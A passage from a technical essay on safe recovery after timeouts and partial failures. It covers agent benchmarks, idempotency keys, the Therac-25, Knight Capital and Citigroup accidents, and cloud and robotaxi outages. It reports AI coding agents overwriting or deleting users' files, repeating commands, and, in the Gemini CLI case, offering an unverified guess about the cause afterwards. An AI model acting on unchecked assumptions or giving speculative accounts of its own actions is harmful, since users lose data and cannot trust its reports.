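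The simplest configuration fails open and saves nothing that survives a crash. The second adds a fail-closed permission check, and the third saves its permissions and an ordinary log to disk. The full runtime also records each action before starting it, sends a key that the target honours, reconciles after a crash, and seals its evidence to make later changes detectable.

| Configuration | Unauthorised effects | Operations per second, Windows | Operations per second, Linux |
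|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 100 of 100 | 20.6 | 319 |
| Fail-closed check only | 0 of 100 | 21.5 | 319 |
| Check, saved permissions and log | 0 of 100 | 11.7 | 163 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 100 | 3.0 | 42 |

In this test, the simple fail-closed check blocked every unauthorised effect without lowering the measured throughput. A check that has to query a permission server over a network would take longer. The full runtime ran at about a seventh of the fail-open speed, mainly because it had to save records.

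On Windows, where Xu stored the output on an external USB drive, the full runtime's median delay was 91 milliseconds longer than the fail-open version's. That difference would be too long for a busy payment service but easily tolerable for a pump that takes 10 seconds per stroke.

During reconciliation after a crash, the full runtime queries the target about each action that has a recorded start but no recorded end. If the target shows the effect, the runtime marks the action as complete. If the target shows that the effect didn't happen, the runtime treats the work as still to be done. If the query can't establish whether the effect happened, the action stays unresolved.

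Xu then removed parts of the full runtime to see what each contributed:

| Version | Repeated effects | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 recoveries succeeded |
| Without the action records | 0 of 300 | 200 of 300 recoveries succeeded, and all 170 effects in one comparison had no final record |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | All 100 crashes after an effect left its outcome unknown |

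Both reduced versions suppressed every duplicate, because the target still honoured the key. But without reconciliation, the runtime could not determine after a crash whether the action had happened. For the pump, vessel 7 would never get a second dose, but nobody could start the next step.

This seems to contradict Li's proposition that keys are enough, but the two programs behave differently after the crash. Li's agent keeps resending with the same key until the service answers, while Xu's runtime reports an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it. Resending shows what happened if the target returns the original result for a repeated key. If the target discards the repeat, or the key has expired, the runtime needs a separate query to find out.

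In a supplementary test with lost and delayed responses, the three simpler configurations each repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials. They repeated every alert and every ticket update but no status changes, because the first status change made the second request's condition false. Such a condition prevents a duplicate without a key, but the agent then gets a rejection and has to work out that its own first request caused it.

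The full runtime also does not mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence. When Xu made those writes fail, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. That proportion largely reflects the test design, because Xu injected the error at four points in the saving process, 25 times each, and three of the points always left the action unresolved. In the pump example, the equivalent would be a full vessel whose batch record won't save. Stopping there keeps the records accurate but delays the batch, so the designer should decide in advance whether the work may continue.

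All of Xu's results are weaker than the number of trials suggests. The 100 trials for unauthorised effects repeated only six cases, and the same code handled each case the same way every time. They show that the mechanism works in the tested program. Xu built both the runtime and the target and has not published the data, so other researchers can't yet check the results.

### Before, during and after the write

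In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. To distinguish poor recovery from inability to do the task, they calculated how often the agent recovered among only the tasks it could complete normally.

In the main study, two small open models worked through 12 business workflows in 2,880 pairs of runs. Without a fault, they succeeded in 83.5% of runs. When the service carried out the write but the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete.

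Larger commercial models did no better. When software automatically resent any failed call, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21% and 22% of cases. As with the automatic retries in LIMBO, the software had often caused the duplicate before the model could act.

Attaching keys raised the two commercial models' recovery to just 33%, because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that tracked the keys. When Sah and colleagues added key tracking to all 12, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates in 960 runs. The 21 remaining failures came from unusable replies by the models. The improvement from key tracking agrees with LIMBO's result, which came from different tasks and fault-injection software, and it is the best-supported finding in these experiments.

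The timing of the fault changed which method helped. On four workflows with several internal steps, the commercial models recovered as follows:

| Method | Fault before the write | Fault halfway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When the fault comes before the write, any method works about equally well, because a retry can't duplicate a write that never happened. When it comes halfway through, almost everything fails. The 26% comes entirely from one workflow, a software deployment, where the check found the new version already running and the agent only had to send users to it. In another workflow, the version-control program Git had left a lock file behind, and the recovery method had no way to remove it. In a third, the check couldn't detect the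 parts of a file that had already uploaded. Recovering from a partial effect requires a way to tell how far the action got and a permitted way to finish or remove it.

The 0% for keys is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of these four services tracked the keys. In LIMBO, keys also let an interrupted batch resume where it stopped, and the duplicate rate for half-finished batches fell from 25% to zero.

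Sah and colleagues' scoring also favored checking before a retry. In a later analysis of lost confirmations, this method succeeded every time in 11 workflows. In seven of those, it couldn't observe the result and did nothing, which counted as a success because the write had already gone through. If the request had been lost instead, doing nothing would have left the task undone.

### Ruling out outcomes one by one

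Zhu and colleagues treat recovery as a process of elimination. Their controller keeps a set B of everything that may have happened and shrinks it after every observation. If it takes action a and observes o, the new set is:

B′ = {f(s, a) : s is in B and obs(s, a) = o}

Here f(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and obs(s, a) is what the controller would then see. After a timeout at the pump, B might contain three possibilities: the request never ran, it ran, or it is still on its way. If the scale has no lag, a reading of zero rules out the possibility that the request ran. If the controller then waits until no request could still be in transit and reads zero again, it can also rule out the possibility that the request is still on its way.

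The controller may take an action only if it causes no new violation in any state that remains in B, however unlikely that state is. If there is even a 1% chance that the request is still on its way, the controller can't resend it without a key. With a key that the pump honours, it can resend at once. The controller declares the task complete only if every remaining state meets the goal and will still meet it after any pending effects arrive.

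Zhu and colleagues tested five ways of choosing among the permitted actions, on 37 combinations of a synthetic task and a hidden outcome. Stopping immediately completed two. Two sets of fixed rules, a method that looked one step ahead and a planner that searched up to six steps ahead each completed the same 28, so for tasks of this size, searching completed no more than a short list of rules. The planner saved about 2% in simulated fees compared with one set of rules, but its choices took 9.5 seconds over all the cases, compared with 0.14 seconds for those rules. An earlier version of the planner completed only 27, because in one case it kept waiting instead of starting a compensation.

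Not all of the nine remaining cases were failures of the method. In some, the service offered no query that could show whether the effect had happened. In one, an authorised request took effect after its permission had expired, and only the service could have stopped it.

Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, also attempted the problem. They completed 9 of 58 runs with the evidence alone and 30 with the planner's advice on the next step added. The same safety check blocked unsafe proposals in both conditions, so the advice improved completion rather than safety.

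Even with advice, the models did worse than the rules. The 58 runs used 29 of the original 37 combinations. The rules must have completed at least 20 of those 29, or 69%, compared with 52% for the advised models. The limit of eight proposals per run may have held the models back, but these results give no reason to have a small language model make this decision if the harness can follow rules instead.

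All of these results depend on the controller having an unusually complete list of possible outcomes, including when a delayed request might arrive and how later attempts might turn out. If a real service can fail in a way that isn't on the list, an action that looks safe may not be.

### From simulated services to a real pump

The percentages describe what happens after a fault that the researchers chose. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 writes a day and duplicates 56% of those still in transit when it stops waiting. If one write in 1,000 is that late, the agent would cause a duplicate about every two days. If only one in 100,000 is, it would cause one about every six months. None of these studies measured how often such faults occur in real services, so an operator has to get that number from the service's own logs.

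The services were also simulated, and none of the four studies drove a physical device. An agent can insert the missing half of a batch into a database, but if a pump stops at 20 ml, its tube may contain an air bubble or the mixture may have already begun to react, and the scale may be inaccurate in ways that a simulated ledger never is.

Since these are preprints that test few services, the patterns are more reliable than the exact rates. LIMBO and UndoBench both found that keys work when services honour them and that automatic retries cause duplicates. Their agreement is good evidence because the two teams wrote their tests separately.

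### After a timeout

The experiments support a fixed order of steps. Before sending anything, the harness should save the time and the key's expiry along with the request and its key. If a timeout follows, it should then:

1. Resend the request with the same key, if the service honours keys for this action, the key is still valid and the permission still holds. An acknowledgement settles the matter.
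2. Query the service if it has no usable key. A complete effect that only this request could have caused means that the work is done. An empty result settles nothing yet.
3. Wait, if the service documents how long a request can stay in transit. Once that time and the lag of the reading have passed, query again. If there is still no effect, send the request again after a fresh permission check.
4. Finish or compensate for a partial effect, if the service allows it and no later step depends on what has already happened. This is a new request with its own permission and key, and it can time out too.
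5. Hand the task to a person in every other case.

A pump that honours keys needs only step 1 unless it stays out of contact. A pump that doesn't honour keys but discards commands more than 60 seconds old needs steps 2 and 3. When the scale shows 20 ml, the harness can request the remaining 30 ml only if the original stroke can't resume and the chemistry tolerates the pause.

The agent can do unrelated work in the meantime, but it should leave vessel 7 alone and make no changes beyond those the original task allowed. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a pilot study, warns that recovering agents also make new wrong writes and delete things. A key can't catch these errors, because they don't repeat earlier calls. The paper recommends comparing the resulting state with the task instead of looking only for repeated calls.

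For the last step, Zhu and colleagues list what the person needs: the original request, the effects known to have happened, the outcomes still possible, the work that remains, the actions still permitted, and the time and money already spent. LIMBO's simulated operator could look up what had actually happened and answered within 15 minutes. But a chemist may have only the same scale to check as the agent, so the harness should give the chemist the scale's readings with their times and keep the vessel blocked until the chemist decides.

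## Accident reports: half-finished and repeated actions

On 26 July 1985, the operator of a radiotherapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, had to judge from the display whether a patient had received a dose, much as a chemist relies on a scale to tell whether a dose reached vessel 7. The display read "no dose", so the operator tried again, and the patient received a massive overdose.

### Five attempts at one treatment

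The machine was a Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays, and a rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses on these machines between June 1985 and January 1987. At Hamilton, events ran as follows:

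1. The operator started the patient's 24th treatment, and the machine stopped after five seconds.
2. The screen showed the error "H-tilt", a "treatment pause" and "no dose".
3. The operator took this to mean that the patient had received nothing, and pressed the P key to proceed.
4. The machine stopped in the same way four more times. After the fifth stop it would not restart without a full reset, and a technician found nothing wrong with it.
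5. The patient complained of burning in her hip. Staff treated six more people on the machine that day.

An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200. She died of her cancer that November. According to the autopsy, she would have lost the hip because of the radiation if she had lived.

AECL never established the cause, and the report doesn't include how many of the five attempts delivered radiation. The company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but couldn't reproduce the fault. It still claimed that its repair had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think a software error is more likely, because investigators attributed a similar-looking later overdose in Yakima, Washington, to software.

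A second accident suggests how a display can show too little. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine stopped and its display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The operator pressed P to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to get help, but he was still in the beam's path. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose.

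The same clinic had another accident three weeks later. The second patient heard a noise, which an AECL engineer attributed to saturation of the ion chambers, the instruments that measure the beam. A saturated chamber can't measure a stronger beam, so a low reading doesn't rule out a high dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in a memo that the program didn't warn operators when the chambers saturated.

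The Therac-25 only looked testable, in Bernstein and colleagues' terms. The operator could read a counter before repeating the action, but the counter could be wrong under the same conditions that caused the overdose. The operators had no reading that distinguished "nothing happened" from "the instrument can't measure what happened", and no rule that blocked another attempt in the second case. A pump has the same weakness if its controller reports 0 ml both when the plunger hasn't moved and when the sensor cable has come loose.

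### Why pressing P seemed reasonable

The operators had seen many harmless stops. One who was involved in an overdose testified that it was "not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine". A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number, and the operator's manual didn't explain them. The operator who testified had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

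Given that history, a pause was very weak evidence of danger, and an operator who called a physicist for every pause would have treated few patients. The design was at fault because it made serious and trivial failures look the same and offered the same one-key remedy for both.

After Hamilton, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, so that the operator couldn't just press P to continue. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. A retry limit is a poor substitute because it is safe only if the first few attempts do no harm, and at Tyler the first attempt burned the patient.

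The Therac-25 also had fewer independent safeguards than its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, with no justification.

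The older machine, the Therac-20, had one of the same bugs. At Tyler, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays by habit, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set the magnets and could treat data entry as finished while somebody was still editing, so the screen and the machine's settings could differ. This is a gap between check and use inside a single computer. After hearing about Tyler, a physicist at the University of Chicago tried the same kind of edit on a Therac-20. He found that the bug explained why its fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students used it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and the hardware circuits then stopped the beam from turning on.

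The same software error blew fuses on a machine with independent interlocks and killed people on a machine without them. The two models also differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence for using a separate interlock than any single accident.

### Seven servers out of eight

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose order router, SMARS, sent customers' orders to the exchanges. For each large "parent" order, SMARS sent out smaller "child" orders until the parent was filled. On 1 August 2012, it kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how this happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

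The cause went back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had used a running count of the shares already bought or sold to determine when to stop. In 2005 programmers moved that count to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

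A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody else checked the work. When the market opened, those seven handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which had no count to stop it.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight lost more than $460 million.

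All 212 requests were valid, and the failure came after Knight's systems had checked them and passed them to SMARS, its order router. Another part of Knight's software had detected that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS, which had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. An at-most-once guarantee has to hold at the last point before the effect, but Knight kept the necessary count in another part of its software.

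The earlier failure was that the update wasn't atomic. It reached only seven of the eight servers, and this partial effect was dangerous because the eighth server then interpreted the flag differently from the others. A closed schema wouldn't have helped, since the flag was on the old server's list of valid fields. If each order had carried a version number, and each server had rejected any version but its own, the eighth server would have rejected orders carrying the new version. Some customers would have had to wait, and someone would have looked into the delay.

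### An undo that spread the fault

Knight's engineers tried to diagnose the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so those seven servers began running Power Peg as well.

Going back to the previous version, though a sensible reflex, failed because the orders had changed as well as the servers. The flag on the orders was now meant to trigger the new function, but the old code still gave it the old meaning. A compensation can go wrong in the same way, for example if an engineer rolls back a pump's software while agents are still sending requests in the new format.

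Knight could have reached a safe state by disconnecting SMARS from the market, but the SEC found that the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Disconnecting would still have had a partial effect, because Knight would have had to sell the shares it had already bought, but the number of shares would have stopped growing.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have served as warnings, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the unexplained shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no program enforced. The screen that showed the positions didn't display the limits, so employees had to remember them.

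Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested this account. Records could confirm or refute its central facts, such as the missed server and the number of trades. The SEC's view that a simple double-check "could have" averted the loss is a judgement, but it is easy to accept.

### Citigroup's basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, at more than $7,600 each, and built a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024).

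The trader did check the total. But the screen calculated it with a price from an outside data feed that was down, so the program used −1 in place of the missing price. The trader saw −58,000,000, recognised the 58 million, and went on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. If the program had left the field blank, or refused to continue without a price, the trader would have had a reason to look at the other fields.

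A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard limits, which no trader could override. The rest came from soft limits, which the trader could dismiss all at once. One soft limit, set at $100 million for the whole basket, was triggered, but its message showed only that the total could not be found for lack of market data. This check failed open, because the program let the trader proceed when it couldn't work out whether the basket was too large.

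The trader chose to override the soft warnings. A last box gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The basket then shrank in stages:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits refused | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
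| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA's values are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. The damage was limited because the trading program was designed to sell gradually over the day. The program had still sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. One European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of selling, and the firm lost $48 million.

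### Refusing part of a request

Citigroup's controls blocked 57% of the basket by value before any trading began. The rest was scheduled to sell slowly and was cancelled partway through, so the firm sold only 0.3% of the full basket. That was still about 24 times as much as the trader had intended to sell.

The hard limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares applied to each order separately. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. Only a limit on the whole basket could have caught the mistake, and London had no hard limit on baskets, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concludes that such a limit would have prevented the incident. There is little doubt of this, since New York's limit was $4 billion, the value of about three average orders.

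The orders that went forward after the refusals also made up a basket that nobody had asked for. The trader wanted one that followed an index, to offset a risk the firm had taken on for a client. Removing the orders that were too large left a different mix of shares, which no longer followed the index properly. Even if the remaining orders had totaled $58 million, they would have been a poor hedge.

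When 58 of 349 orders in a basket exceed a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares, the most likely explanation is a mistake that affects all 349. The system treated each refusal as evidence about only that order and let the others through.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, also fined Citigroup over the 2022 sale. Its *Final Notice* (2024) describes an earlier failure at the firm that did similar damage on a smaller scale. In May 2018, a client wanted to move a holding from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the same closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

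Refusing both orders left no partial effect. But the monitoring software displayed the two orders as if they were unrelated, and the staff who watched for rejections noticed only the purchase. They split it in two and sent it again. The first 2 million shares went through, but the rest missed the deadline. Nobody saw the rejected sale until the market had closed, by which time the firm had bought 2 million shares and sold none. Its purchase had pushed up the price, and when the price fell back the next morning, the firm lost $2.7 million.

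Partial refusal is right when the items are independent. If an agent sends a newsletter to 300 people and three addresses are invalid, the other 297 people should still get it. The gate usually lacks the information to determine whether items belong together, so the sender, which has it, should include it in any request for several actions. For example, a batch of doses for vessels 1 to 12 could carry a field set to "all" or "each". If the field is missing, the gate should treat the request as "all", because a refused batch can be sent again, while a partly completed one may be useless.

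Even with "each", the gate should hold the whole batch when an unusually large share of it fails. The threshold is a matter of judgement. If one dose in 12 exceeds its limit, the chemist may have mistyped a number, but if five do, somebody has probably entered the whole list in the wrong unit.

Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion on London baskets eleven days after the sale, and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit would still allow a sale nearly 70 times the size of the one the trader wanted. A fixed limit can catch an absurdly large order, but the firm still depends on warnings that a trader can dismiss to catch ordinary mistakes, such as an extra zero.

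### A folder that didn't exist

Accidents involving AI agents are much less well documented. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to Slashdot, he couldn't find the folder on his desktop afterwards.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, an agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. It tried to move files into the folder one after another, and those moves overwrote all but one of the files.

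Moving files one at a time to a folder that doesn't exist can destroy all but the last one. Some ordinary file commands give the first file the folder's name instead. Each later file then takes the same name and can replace the one before it. Every move may report success, because the command did what it is documented to do.

Nothing guaranteed that a later step would run only if the earlier one had taken effect. The agent could have listed the folder's contents before the first move. It could also have used a form of the command that refuses to overwrite anything, which would have limited the loss even if the agent still assumed the folder existed. The safest method, which follows Saltzer and Kaashoek's rule about the only copy, is to copy all the files, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals. Each of these precautions takes little work, and a harness could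 enforce them without relying on the model.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. It comes from Gupta's own report, and the database's editors describe the session record he supplied as "purported". The agent's explanation deserves even less weight. In its closing message, quoted in the discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* by Gupta (username anuraag2601), the agent guessed that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to an unknown location. According to the database, they were overwritten. The agent added that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder, so it couldn't test this guess.

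Agents also mistake success for failure. In *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, a user running an April 2025 version of the code editor Cursor reported that the agent sometimes didn't notice a command had worked and tried it again in other forms, so it ran more than once. This often happened when the agent moved or renamed files. The user noted that the output window was sometimes empty even though the command had worked. Neither reading of an empty window is a safe default, because an agent that assumes failure will repeat the action, while one that assumes success may carry on without a folder it needs.

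In another user's report, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, an agent running OpenAI's Codex tried to delete a small temporary folder and appears to have deleted the contents of the whole workspace. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, far longer than a small folder should need. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but the user suspects that the folder's name got lost as the command passed through two command interpreters, which would make this another failure caused by parsers that disagree.

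### How far a case report goes

One well-documented accident is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. In February 1986, AECL sent the clinic in Yakima two pages of technical reasons why a Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's injury. It added that there had apparently been no similar cases, although the Hamilton accident had happened seven months earlier. The clinic recorded the cause as unknown, and about a year later the same machine overdosed another patient.

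The six known overdoses on the eleven Therac-25 machines can't be turned into a rate per treatment, because the number of treatments and the number of unreported overdoses are both unknown. When the accidents happened, American law required manufacturers to report serious injuries but didn't require hospitals to. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the US Congress's auditors, which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

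The published cases are the ones that did serious damage. A bug in one university's Therac-20 blew fuses for as long as the university had owned the machine, but the interlocks worked, so nobody filed an accident report. Regulators investigated Knight after it lost an enormous amount of money, and Citigroup after a visible fall in the market.

Even the best of these accounts have gaps. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed its software. Regulators wrote their notices to establish that a firm broke the rules, so the notices list the controls that would have stopped the accident but don't estimate how many legitimate orders those controls would have blocked.

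With those limits in mind, the four cases have one feature in common. Somebody, or some program, acted on a substitute for the effect, and the truth came from a source further along:

| Case | Basis for continuing | What revealed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Hamilton | A display that read "no dose" | The patient's injury |
| Knight Capital | A router with no count of completed trades | Shares piling up in an account |
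| Citigroup, 2022 | A total calculated without a price | The trader's risk report |
| Gemini CLI | An assumption that the folder existed | The user's search for the folder |

Citigroup's trader found the mistake through something close to reconciliation. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting it to show a position of about $1.1 billion on one side of the market. It showed $800 million on the other side, and the figure was changing fast. Two monitoring teams had missed the mistake. One was covering for absent colleagues and didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

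In three of the cases, missing information also looked like a harmless value. The dose display showed nothing delivered, the absent price became −1, and the failed command gave the agent no reason to stop. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a fourth example, from May 2021, in which Citigroup's software sent an exchange 1,066,493 orders for a single stock. Months earlier, the firm had switched off a redundant check, and a bug had also switched off the control against duplicate orders. That control produced the alerts, so the monitoring staff saw none. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and staff stopped the orders by 14:45. At the reported rate of about 600 a second, a million orders take about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for some time before anybody noticed it.

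If the pump's volume counter sends no reading, the controller should therefore record "unknown" instead of 0 ml, and the gate should refuse another dose to vessel 7 until the scale or a chemist supplies the missing figure. The scale should have its own cable and power supply, so that a fault in the counter's cable or power supply doesn't also cut off the scale's readings.

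## Outage reports and behavioural tests: what refusing costs

If the cable to the pump's volume counter breaks on a Friday evening, a gate that refuses every dose without a reading protects vessel 7 all weekend, but it also stops every other batch that needs the pump. Accident reports rarely include this kind of loss. Operators' reports on their own outages are a better source, because in several recent outages the protective system caused the harm.

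### A blank policy at Google Cloud

Requests to Google Cloud's services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the sender is authorised and hasn't used up its quota. On 12 June 2025 the program crashed around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report:

1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. The code didn't handle errors, and no policy used it yet, so the region-by-region rollout never ran it.
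2. At about 10:45 on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds.
3. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.
4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had turned off the new check everywhere, using a switch that its programmers had built in.
5. One large American region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because all the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database.

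According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, the failure didn't directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, but many products returned errors to new requests.

The program that checked quotas also checked permissions, so a crash in one check disabled both. Nobody at Google had decided that a faulty quota policy should stop all these requests. The two checks need different defaults. If Google lets requests through for an hour without checking quotas, some customers will use more than their allowance, which Google can sort out later, but letting requests through without checking permissions may allow a stranger to read a customer's files.

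Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check fails. The report doesn't specify whether this covers every check, which matters because failing open is sensible for quotas but would be reckless for permissions.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November to a file that lists the traits its software uses to recognise bots. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it. The main disruption lasted about three hours according to the company's timeline, but two hours and ten minutes according to a later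 post.

Cloudflare's products failed in different ways:

| Product | What it lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New traffic software | Bot scores | Visitors got error pages |
| Old traffic software | Bot scores | Every visitor scored zero, so rules against bots also blocked people |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | New logins | Access refused them, but people already logged in could continue |
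| Email Security | A source of sender reputations | Mail still arrived, with less accurate spam detection |

The last two responses are reasonable, since an extra spam message does less harm than an intruder in a company's payroll system. The second response is the hardest to defend. The zero stood for missing information, like Citigroup's price of −1, but the next program treated it as a real value.

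The second outage, on 5 December, began while engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch they had never used on that type of rule. This triggered an old bug that, according to Cloudflare (2025), disrupted 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. An emergency switch therefore needs testing on every kind of rule it may have to turn off.

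Cloudflare's own protections also slowed the repairs. Its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), acknowledges that security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a service that was down.

Some customers managed to route their traffic around Cloudflare, which amounted to failing open. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Aaron Turner of IANS Research, who estimated that several prominent sites went without Cloudflare's protection for about eight hours, longer than the outage itself. One company he was working with saw a huge increase in logged activity and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. Nobody has published a count of successful break-ins, so the harm done in those eight hours is unknown.

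### Falling back to the last good file

After the December outage, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. If its software can't read a new configuration file, it now keeps using the last one that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If no earlier file is available, the product fails open or closed, depending on which its engineers judged less harmful; bot detection, for example, fails open.

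The company also now spreads most configuration changes gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if errors rise. Staff have backup authorisation routes to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April. These routes are better than a bypass because they still check who is requesting access.

The evidence that this works comes from Cloudflare itself. While the programme was running, another Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026 withdrew some customers' routes to the Internet. A few months without a major outage since May wouldn't prove much, because outages as severe as November's are rare. Cloudflare described that one as its worst since 2019.

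Falling back to old data is safer for bot detection than for permissions. An old detection file misses some new bots, while an old permission list may still admit an employee who left yesterday. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered access decisions. A system that uses an old permission list should therefore limit the list's age and send urgent withdrawals of access by a separate route.

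### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

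GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports nearly 1,600 Waymo stops of two minutes or longer and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. One car reportedly delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. These numbers are second-hand, but they suggest that much of the disruption fell on people who weren't using Waymo.

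Asking for confirmation was reasonable for each car on its own, but one power cut made many of them ask at once, like a common-cause fault in a set of float switches. Ten remote workers who each answer one request a minute could easily handle eight requests a minute. If 20 arrived every minute, the queue would grow by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take 30 minutes to reach a worker.

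Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

One remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo began sending its cars more information about regional power cuts. Another is to add spare capacity. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A laboratory that sends doubtful doses to a chemist faces the same choice, and should plan for a sensor failure that makes every dose doubtful.

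Waymo's cars have blocked streets again since then. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and held up traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026) describes a similar problem in November, when the water was three feet deep in places. These incidents don't show that the December remedy failed, because a car can stop for reasons other than the problem it addressed, and a car should stop before deep water.

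### A safe manoeuvre that did harm

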